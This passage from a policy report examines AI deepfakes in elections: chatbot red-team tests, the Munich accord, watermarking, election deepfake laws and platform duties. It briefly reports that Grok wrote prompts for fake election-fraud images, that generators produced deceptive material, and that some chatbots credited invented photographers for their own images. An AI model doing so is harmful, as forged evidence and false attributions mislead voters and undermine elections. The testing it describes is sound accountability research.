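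The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, ran newer tests between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of its researchers, described them to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team asked the main chatbots for a hundred image prompts that would produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused on the grounds that this would spread disinformation, but Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote them. The team then gave the prompts to image and media generators, and every one produced at least some deceptive material, often very convincing. One ChatGPT model refused to forge a federal document that another then produced.

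In the tests, every chatbot disputed every election conspiracy theory that the researchers put to it, even when asked repeatedly. However, half of all the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

In October the researchers repeated their image tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), published on 22 October, reported that only one company had made real safety improvements. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced a change on 20 October, possibly too late for the retest to measure. ChatGPT now turns requests for scenes of election interference into cartoons, so that nobody mistakes them for photographs. This is a sensible middle course between refusing and complying, and it resembles what the Indian consultant Ritwick Shrivastav did by choice, though a cartoon can still spread a false story.

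These tests all measure whether a tool produces the content, which is only part of enforcement. A company might let a picture through and close the account the next day, after the tester has stopped looking. But such a ban would do little against a fake released on the eve of a vote. The testers also chose prompts to probe for weaknesses, so 41% is not the share of ordinary political requests that went wrong. The tests are strong evidence that companies did not reliably prevent deceptive content, but they provide little evidence about how often companies punished it.

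Evidence about punishment comes mostly from the companies' own reports on the influence operations they have caught. These reports show that OpenAI, at least, bans some accounts, but they do not include the number of violations it missed, which an outsider would need to judge enforcement.

### What the Munich accord achieved

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies jointly promised to deal with deceptive AI in that year's elections. By then Taiwan and Pakistan had voted, and Indonesia had voted two days before. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 27 companies signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

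The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) is a voluntary framework with eight commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to assess their models for election risks, work towards machine-readable marks on realistic AI content, and tell the public what they were doing. The wording is cautious, with phrases such as "seeking to" and "working toward", so a company could keep most of the promises by trying, even if it failed.

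The accord covers convincing fake audio, video and images of candidates, officials and other people involved in an election, as in the Biden robocall and the Slovak recording. It also covers false information about how to vote. It leaves out ordinary deceptive text, such as John Mark Dougan's rewritten news articles or STOIC's comments, and models meant mainly for business customers, although vendors produced much of 2024's campaign content.

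The Brennan Center checked what the companies reported about their progress. They could report it in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, on the accord's website or in reply to a request from the center. About 85% gave Warner some information, but only twelve answered the center. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded every time. Others were vague. X, for example, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" without describing what they did.

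These scores measure how fully companies reported, because the center accepted their claims without checking them. A company that did a lot but wrote little would score badly, and the reverse is also possible. The accord gave outsiders no way to audit the companies. Just Security called its transparency terms weak compared with the Santa Clara Principles, a standard under which social media companies should publish figures on enforcement and the accuracy of automated decisions. If OpenAI had published such figures, it would have reported how many images its safeguards missed as well as its 250,000 refusals.

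The commitments ran only "through 2024". Norden told Hendrix in August 2026 that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reporting under it. Warner had tried again in March 2026, asking 17 companies by letter for concrete measures against manipulated media (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). In October, senior Democratic lawmakers were still asking social media companies and AI developers for stronger safeguards (DiMolfetta, 2026).

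### Labels and watermarks

Deployers can also mark what their tools produce, which does not require them to judge anyone's motives. They can add a visible label or logo to show viewers that AI was involved. C2PA, a technical standard, lets them attach a signed record of where a file came from and how people edited it. Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark in the picture or sound itself.

Each of these marks can be lost. Anyone can crop out a logo, and a screenshot does not keep the C2PA record. OpenAI adopted SynthID alongside C2PA in 2026 because SynthID's hidden signal can survive screenshots, but according to research cited by Daepp and colleagues, people can easily remove any kind of watermark. Bernard notes that OpenAI's checking tool comes with a warning that both signals can be stripped. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer need not add a mark at all. A missing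 mark is therefore no evidence that a recording is genuine.

When a mark does survive, it is good evidence of which tool was used but weak evidence of who used it. In June 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott posted a picture that seemed to show a female version of the Senate candidate James Talarico. PolitiFact reports that a check with Google's Gemini showed that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it, whereas the tool could not be identified for most of the 2024 images. The check does not establish whether Abbott's staff, a consultant or a stranger typed the prompt, and only Google's account records could help with that.

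Voters have trouble using the marks because companies do not reliably read one another's. OpenAI's public checker looks for OpenAI's own watermark, so it cannot rule out that another company's tool made a picture. Many people ask a chatbot instead, but *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots could not identify AI-made media, even their own. Some credited a made-up photographer for a picture they had generated. Norden said that after a Californian marking law took effect on 2 August, only Gemini read the embedded information and improved. It also gave more cautious answers.

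Labels that rely on the uploader's honesty can miss AI content that the uploader doesn't disclose. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" label on one AI ad in the Texas primaries. Senator John Cornyn's video of his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog" had no disclosure, though detection tools put the probability of AI at 99%. YouTube's label is also part of its page, so a copy of a labeled video on another site would not carry it.

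Even so, default marks may be worth having, because many creators leave them in place. Daepp and colleagues reached that conclusion from their interviews in India. Some creators wanted viewers to recognise the AI, and others have no reason to spend time removing a logo. The study gives no count, and the creators interviewed were willing to discuss their work with researchers, so the habit is probably rarer among forgers. But removing a default mark is a deliberate step, which could help a prosecutor prove that a forger intended to deceive. If the start-up had put an audible notice at the start of every clone, someone would have had to cut it out before the hospital recording could pass as genuine.

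Default marks therefore work best on content from the least deceptive makers. They would have identified many party illustrations and memes, but hardly any of Dougan's articles. The marks also help only when someone checks for them, and in 2026 platforms left French party images unlabelled even when the files carried a watermark.

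## The case for safeguards aimed at users and distributors

A law against forgery applies even if the forger strips out a watermark or chooses a tool that never adds one. If it is a crime to fake a candidate's voice before a vote, the treasurer who ordered the hospital recording can be prosecuted whether the engineer used the start-up's website or an open-weight model on her own laptop. Legislators can also impose duties on the services that carry the recording, such as Facebook or a phone company.

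The case for safeguards aimed at users and distributors rests on the premises that investigators can identify the people responsible, that those people are within reach of the law, and that penalties deter deception without silencing satirists or campaigns that clone their own candidate's voice.

### Which makers the law can find and reach

| Maker | Can investigators identify them? | Can courts reach them? | Would penalties deter only deception? |
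|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and parties | Usually, unless they use anonymous pages | Yes, at home | Mostly, if authorised clones are exempt |
| Vendors | Often, through payments and messages | Yes, if they work in the country | Mostly, for firms with a name to protect |
| Foreign governments and their contractors | Sometimes, through intelligence or AI companies' records | Hardly ever | No, they have little to fear |
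| Supporters and satirists | Easily if they use their own names, otherwise with a platform's help | Usually | They would deter some satire too |
| Fraudsters and content farms | Seldom | Seldom, since many work abroad | Hardly, since fraudsters already risk prison |

The IPIE's figures give a rough upper limit on what such laws could have done in 2024. Parties account for at most about 33 of the roughly 148 harmful incidents, and the "other" group for at most 19. Even if all of those makers were in the country concerned, reporters had named someone its courts could reach in only about 35% of the harmful cases. The rest had a foreign source or no known source.

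Police and regulators can trace the source of AI content better than reporters can, because they can demand records. In New Hampshire, they had Steve Kramer's name 16 days after the first complaint. In Slovakia, two inquiries ended without a suspect, but the police had not questioned the man who first published the recording. Some of the 46% of incidents with no known source may therefore be cases that nobody with legal powers seriously investigated.

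### What held makers back in Taiwan and India

Daepp and colleagues examined what limited five kinds of actor and found that fear of the law and loss of reputation mattered most for people with a lasting identity. An Indian influencer said an arrest had made him more careful about the facts in his posts. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a successful Instagram page and a marketing firm, said his industry was so small that he would lose work if people caught him doing something shady. Divyendra Jadoun stopped making deepfakes for a time after the scandal over the fake video of Rashmika Mandanna. Daepp and colleagues expect legal risk to restrain political campaigns too, because campaigns are easy to find.

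The same pressures hardly affected the other actors. Troll groups, networks of mostly anonymous accounts that coordinate their posts, have no reputation to lose. A content farm can delete its old posts, rename the page and sell it. State actors, which appeared only in Taiwan in the study, operate from abroad. Taiwan can imprison people for distributing deepfakes of candidates, but that does not threaten an operator in mainland China.

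A more general limit is that a fake has to fit what people already find plausible. Eve Chiu of the Taiwan FactCheck Center knew that a video of an American member of Congress backing a Taiwanese party was false because a real statement would have made headlines around the world. Daepp and colleagues think this helps explain why makers saved deceptive fakes for short periods of confusion, such as border clashes and the media blackout before a vote.

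Most evidence on deterrence comes from people who had reason to present themselves as law-abiding. The consultants who told Outlook Business about fakes in the 2023 Indian state elections could have been taken to court, but the law did not stop them. The risk to a maker's reputation also depends on what their own side will tolerate. In the 2026 American midterms, ads for the Senate candidates Mike Collins and Ken Paxton showed AI versions of their opponents and carried the sponsors' names.

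### Election deepfake laws and their results

Governments have placed the duty on different people, and almost none of their laws has produced a penalty for content from 2024.

| Law | Who carries the duty | Status | Action over 2024 content |
|---|---|---|---|
| US robocall law, applied to AI voices | Callers | Applied to AI voices since February 2024 | Civil judgment against Kramer |
| Minnesota's deepfake law | Anyone who spreads a deepfake or contracts to spread one | In force in February 2026, with a challenge continuing | None known |
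| California's AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes deceptive election content | A judge struck it down in August 2025 | None known; blocked within weeks |
| California's AB 2655 | Large online platforms | A judge struck it down in August 2025; the state appealed | None; it was due to start in January 2025 |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | Anyone who distributes deceptive election advertisements | A judge struck it down in January 2026 | None known |
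| South Korea's election law | Anyone who makes, edits or spreads realistic AI campaign material | In force | 129 items in breach; no fines until December 2025 |
| India's IT Rules, as amended | Mainly platforms | In force since 20 February 2026 | None; the amendments came too late |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers, and people who use AI professionally | In force since 2 August 2026, with a short delay for older tools | None; the duties came too late |

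Kramer is the clearest case of someone penalized over 2024 content, though the robocall law was used only in the civil judgment, not in the FCC's fine.

Minnesota's 2023 law applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake within 90 days of an election if they know, or should know, that it is a deepfake, lack the consent of the person shown, and intend to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. Candidates for state or local office who break the law can lose the nomination or the office.

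This law would cover the hospital recording, but not everyone behind it would be liable. The consultancy spread it, and the treasurer is liable if his contract covered spreading it. The engineer only made and sold a file, so she might not be liable. The radio host would be liable only if she should have known the recording was fake and meant to affect the vote.

Chris Kohls, who made the Harris parody, challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Elon Musk's unlabelled post of the video. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the appeal court's reasoning that Kohls had no case at that stage because his video carried a parody label and so was not a deepfake under the law. The unlabelled post Franson shared arguably was one. The law thus treats the satirist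 differently from the person who drops the label, which is the right place to draw the line. But the judges refused to suspend it only because Franson had waited 16 months to sue, and they did not decide whether it is constitutional.

California's AB 2839 prohibited deceptive digital content that was likely to harm a candidate, and let anyone who received it sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes but struck the law down. He found that it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one, and that it treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than satirists. He also found it too vague, and thought the state could have protected elections while restricting less speech.

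California argued that satirists only had to add a disclaimer. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, says the required text was too large to fit on his videos. Mendez concluded that the law censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

A narrower California law requires candidates and political action committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that the first ruling against AB 2839, in October 2024, left this disclosure law in force. The law applies only to sponsors whom investigators can already identify, not to hobbyists.

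U.S. District Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a similar Hawaii law in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), on the last working day before it was due to apply to that year's elections. The law punished people for recklessly risking harm to a candidate's prospects, even if no harm followed. Park objected that officials would have to judge that risk for themselves and could favour one side.

In December 2023, South Korea's parliament banned realistic AI campaign material for the 90 days before an election, whoever made it. According to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*, offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won (about $34,000). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that legislators first leaned towards allowing such material with a label, but changed course after one member argued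 that fake videos were too hard to define in law.

In under three weeks before the April 2024 election, South Korean officials found 129 deepfakes that broke election rules, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). Nobody seems to have paid a fine for them. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes fines of 5 million won each for two people in December 2025 as the first enforcement of the rules.

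In practice the ban works mostly by removing posts. By 20 May 2026 the election commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 posts connected with that year's local elections. It had also issued 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, or about one action against a person for every 250 posts. One complaint concerned a would-be district mayor who was easy to find because he had used his own account to upload a fake news report that *TIME* had endorsed him. When an AI picture of the politician Cho Kuk carrying shopping through a market spread in May, his campaign denied making it, and thousands of people had already seen it.

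The Korean ban fails to spare authorised use, because it has no exception for a candidate's consent. In 2022 the presidential candidate Yoon Suk Yeol campaigned with an openly artificial avatar that answered voters' questions. A realistic avatar would now be illegal in the last three months of a campaign.

India's amended rules put most of the work on platforms. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) lists duties to label synthetic material, record its origin and remove unlawful content within three hours of a notice. The previous limit was 36 hours, according to DW. The most direct change for makers may be a requirement, reported in Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026), that platforms tell users at least every three months about the consequences of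 breaking the rules.

In the European Union, people who use AI professionally and fail to disclose a deep fake have risked a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Only the requirement for a machine-readable mark was delayed. Providers of tools already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 December that the deadline had arrived, and it has now passed.

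The exemption for personal posts protects hobbyists. The disclosure duty would have covered some images from French parties in 2024, but it would hardly have affected the Slovak recording, because its maker would not have labeled it.

### Free speech, partisan enforcement and identity

American judges have mainly argued that the state should answer false speech with true speech. In the case excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), Hawaii's expert said that deepfakes are realistic, memorable and spread too fast for a correction to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert answered that the same is true of written falsehoods and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces their spread. Judge Park sided with the plaintiffs, adding that Hawaii could teach voters to recognise fakes and enforce its existing laws on defamation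 and on false information about voting. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for satirical commentary.

The reply to the judges is strongest for a fake released just before the vote, such as the Slovak clip, which appeared during the campaign silence. But a prosecution would also have come too late to correct the record. A criminal law helps in such cases only if it deters the maker, and the makers it is most likely to deter are those with reputations to protect.

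Governments may also use these laws against opponents. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, publicly denounced Kohls's parody of the Democratic presidential candidate shortly before signing the two laws that Kohls challenged. Indian officials can order platforms to remove anything illegal under any Indian law, including laws on public order, and a platform with three hours to decide has little reason to defend a joke about a minister. South Korea's election commission told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why it interferes with posts that fans made to show support.

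Legislators can reduce this risk by leaving enforcement to courts or an independent election body instead of a ministry, letting only the person portrayed sue, and requiring the authorities to publish every removal order. But these protections are weakest in the countries that most need them. In Pakistan, Imran Khan's party was already campaigning under official restrictions, and a ban like South Korea's would have given the authorities a legal reason to suppress his cloned speeches. A rule that required only a label would have been safer, since the party had already captioned the speeches.

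Rules aimed at makers also encourage governments to collect identities. Outlook Money's *India's IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) reports that platforms must embed permanent identifiers so that AI content can be traced to its source. The danger is modest if the identifier names only the tool, but if it leads to an account holder, the police can use it to find a dissident as easily as a forger.

The New Hampshire case suggests that investigators can often manage without a system that registers every user of a voice tool in advance. They found Kramer through records that companies already held. A rule requiring companies to keep account records for a limited time, and to release them only under a court order, would preserve most of investigators' ability to trace people this way, though it would not help with software that people run themselves.

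### Phone companies, platforms and messaging services

Phone companies are the easiest distributors to regulate because they are few, they answer to a national regulator, and their duties do not require anyone to judge political speech. If Lingo Telecom had checked that Kramer's supplier was entitled to use Kathy Sullivan's number, other companies would have been more likely to block or flag the calls, whether the voice came from software or an impressionist. This check would not have affected the Indian campaigns' calls in cloned voices, which had paying clients and, in most reported cases, the candidate's consent. For those calls, the useful safeguard is to require the caller to say that the voice is artificial.

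Platforms are harder to regulate, particularly in the United States. California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Goldman's *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law* (2024) pointed out that anyone could have made the report. A campaign could therefore have had its volunteers report every unflattering video of its candidate. Mendez struck the law down under Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The state appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes some of them.

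A law that depends on intent also has little effect on platforms. In the Minnesota litigation, a judge dismissed X's Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes to influence an election (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). X had said that it did not care why users posted them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, rather than judge each post. Calabrese and Müller, in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, credit it with some extra precautions in 2024 but note that many of the authorities enforcing it are understaffed. South Korea's law on false information requires transparency reports every six months on complaints and the action taken, according to ASIS International.

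Messaging services cannot take on the same duties. They cannot read encrypted messages. A South Korean official said the commission struggles to find fakes in closed KakaoTalk chats. Services can still let members report messages, and can limit group size and how often people forward a message, but these limits slow legitimate campaigns as much as dishonest ones.

### Whether distribution is the bottleneck

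Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers have argued that getting people to see a fake is harder than making one. If so, safeguards should focus on platforms, which can detect automated accounts and limit how widely a stranger's post spreads. The argument fits hobbyists well, and it also fits the Russian websites of 2025, most of which had hardly any audience.

Campaigns in India could get around the same limits by paying for distribution on the grey market that Daepp and colleagues describe. Distribution was hard to get without money, but a party could treat it as an ordinary expense.

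In Romania, the ultranationalist Călin Georgescu won the first round of the 2024 presidential election after a TikTok advertising campaign with opaque funding, and the authorities then cancelled the election. Romanian law required the advertisements to be labelled as political and TikTok's own policy banned them, but Calabrese and Müller report that TikTok neither labelled nor removed them. TikTok disputed research that found its recommendations favoured Georgescu. The controversy centred on money and recommendations rather than AI, so a rule about deepfakes would not have addressed it.

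Buying distribution weakens platform limits, but it can help investigators. Every influencer, group owner and content farm that takes money knows about the campaign, and many payments leave a record. The EU's political advertising rules use this by requiring publishers to name the sponsor of a paid message. Such a rule would do less where buyers pay cash for a WhatsApp group. Daepp and colleagues suggest showing users whether an account has spread deceptive fakes before. The marker would have to stay with the account after a name change, or a content farm could remove it by renaming its page.

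Some distributors already have huge audiences and need neither money nor a platform's help to reach them. Donald Trump posted the fake Taylor Swift endorsement to such an audience, and Musk did the same with the Harris parody. A law like Minnesota's could apply to a politician who knowingly shares a realistic fake without its label. A platform rule would have been a weaker check on Musk, who owned the platform he posted on.
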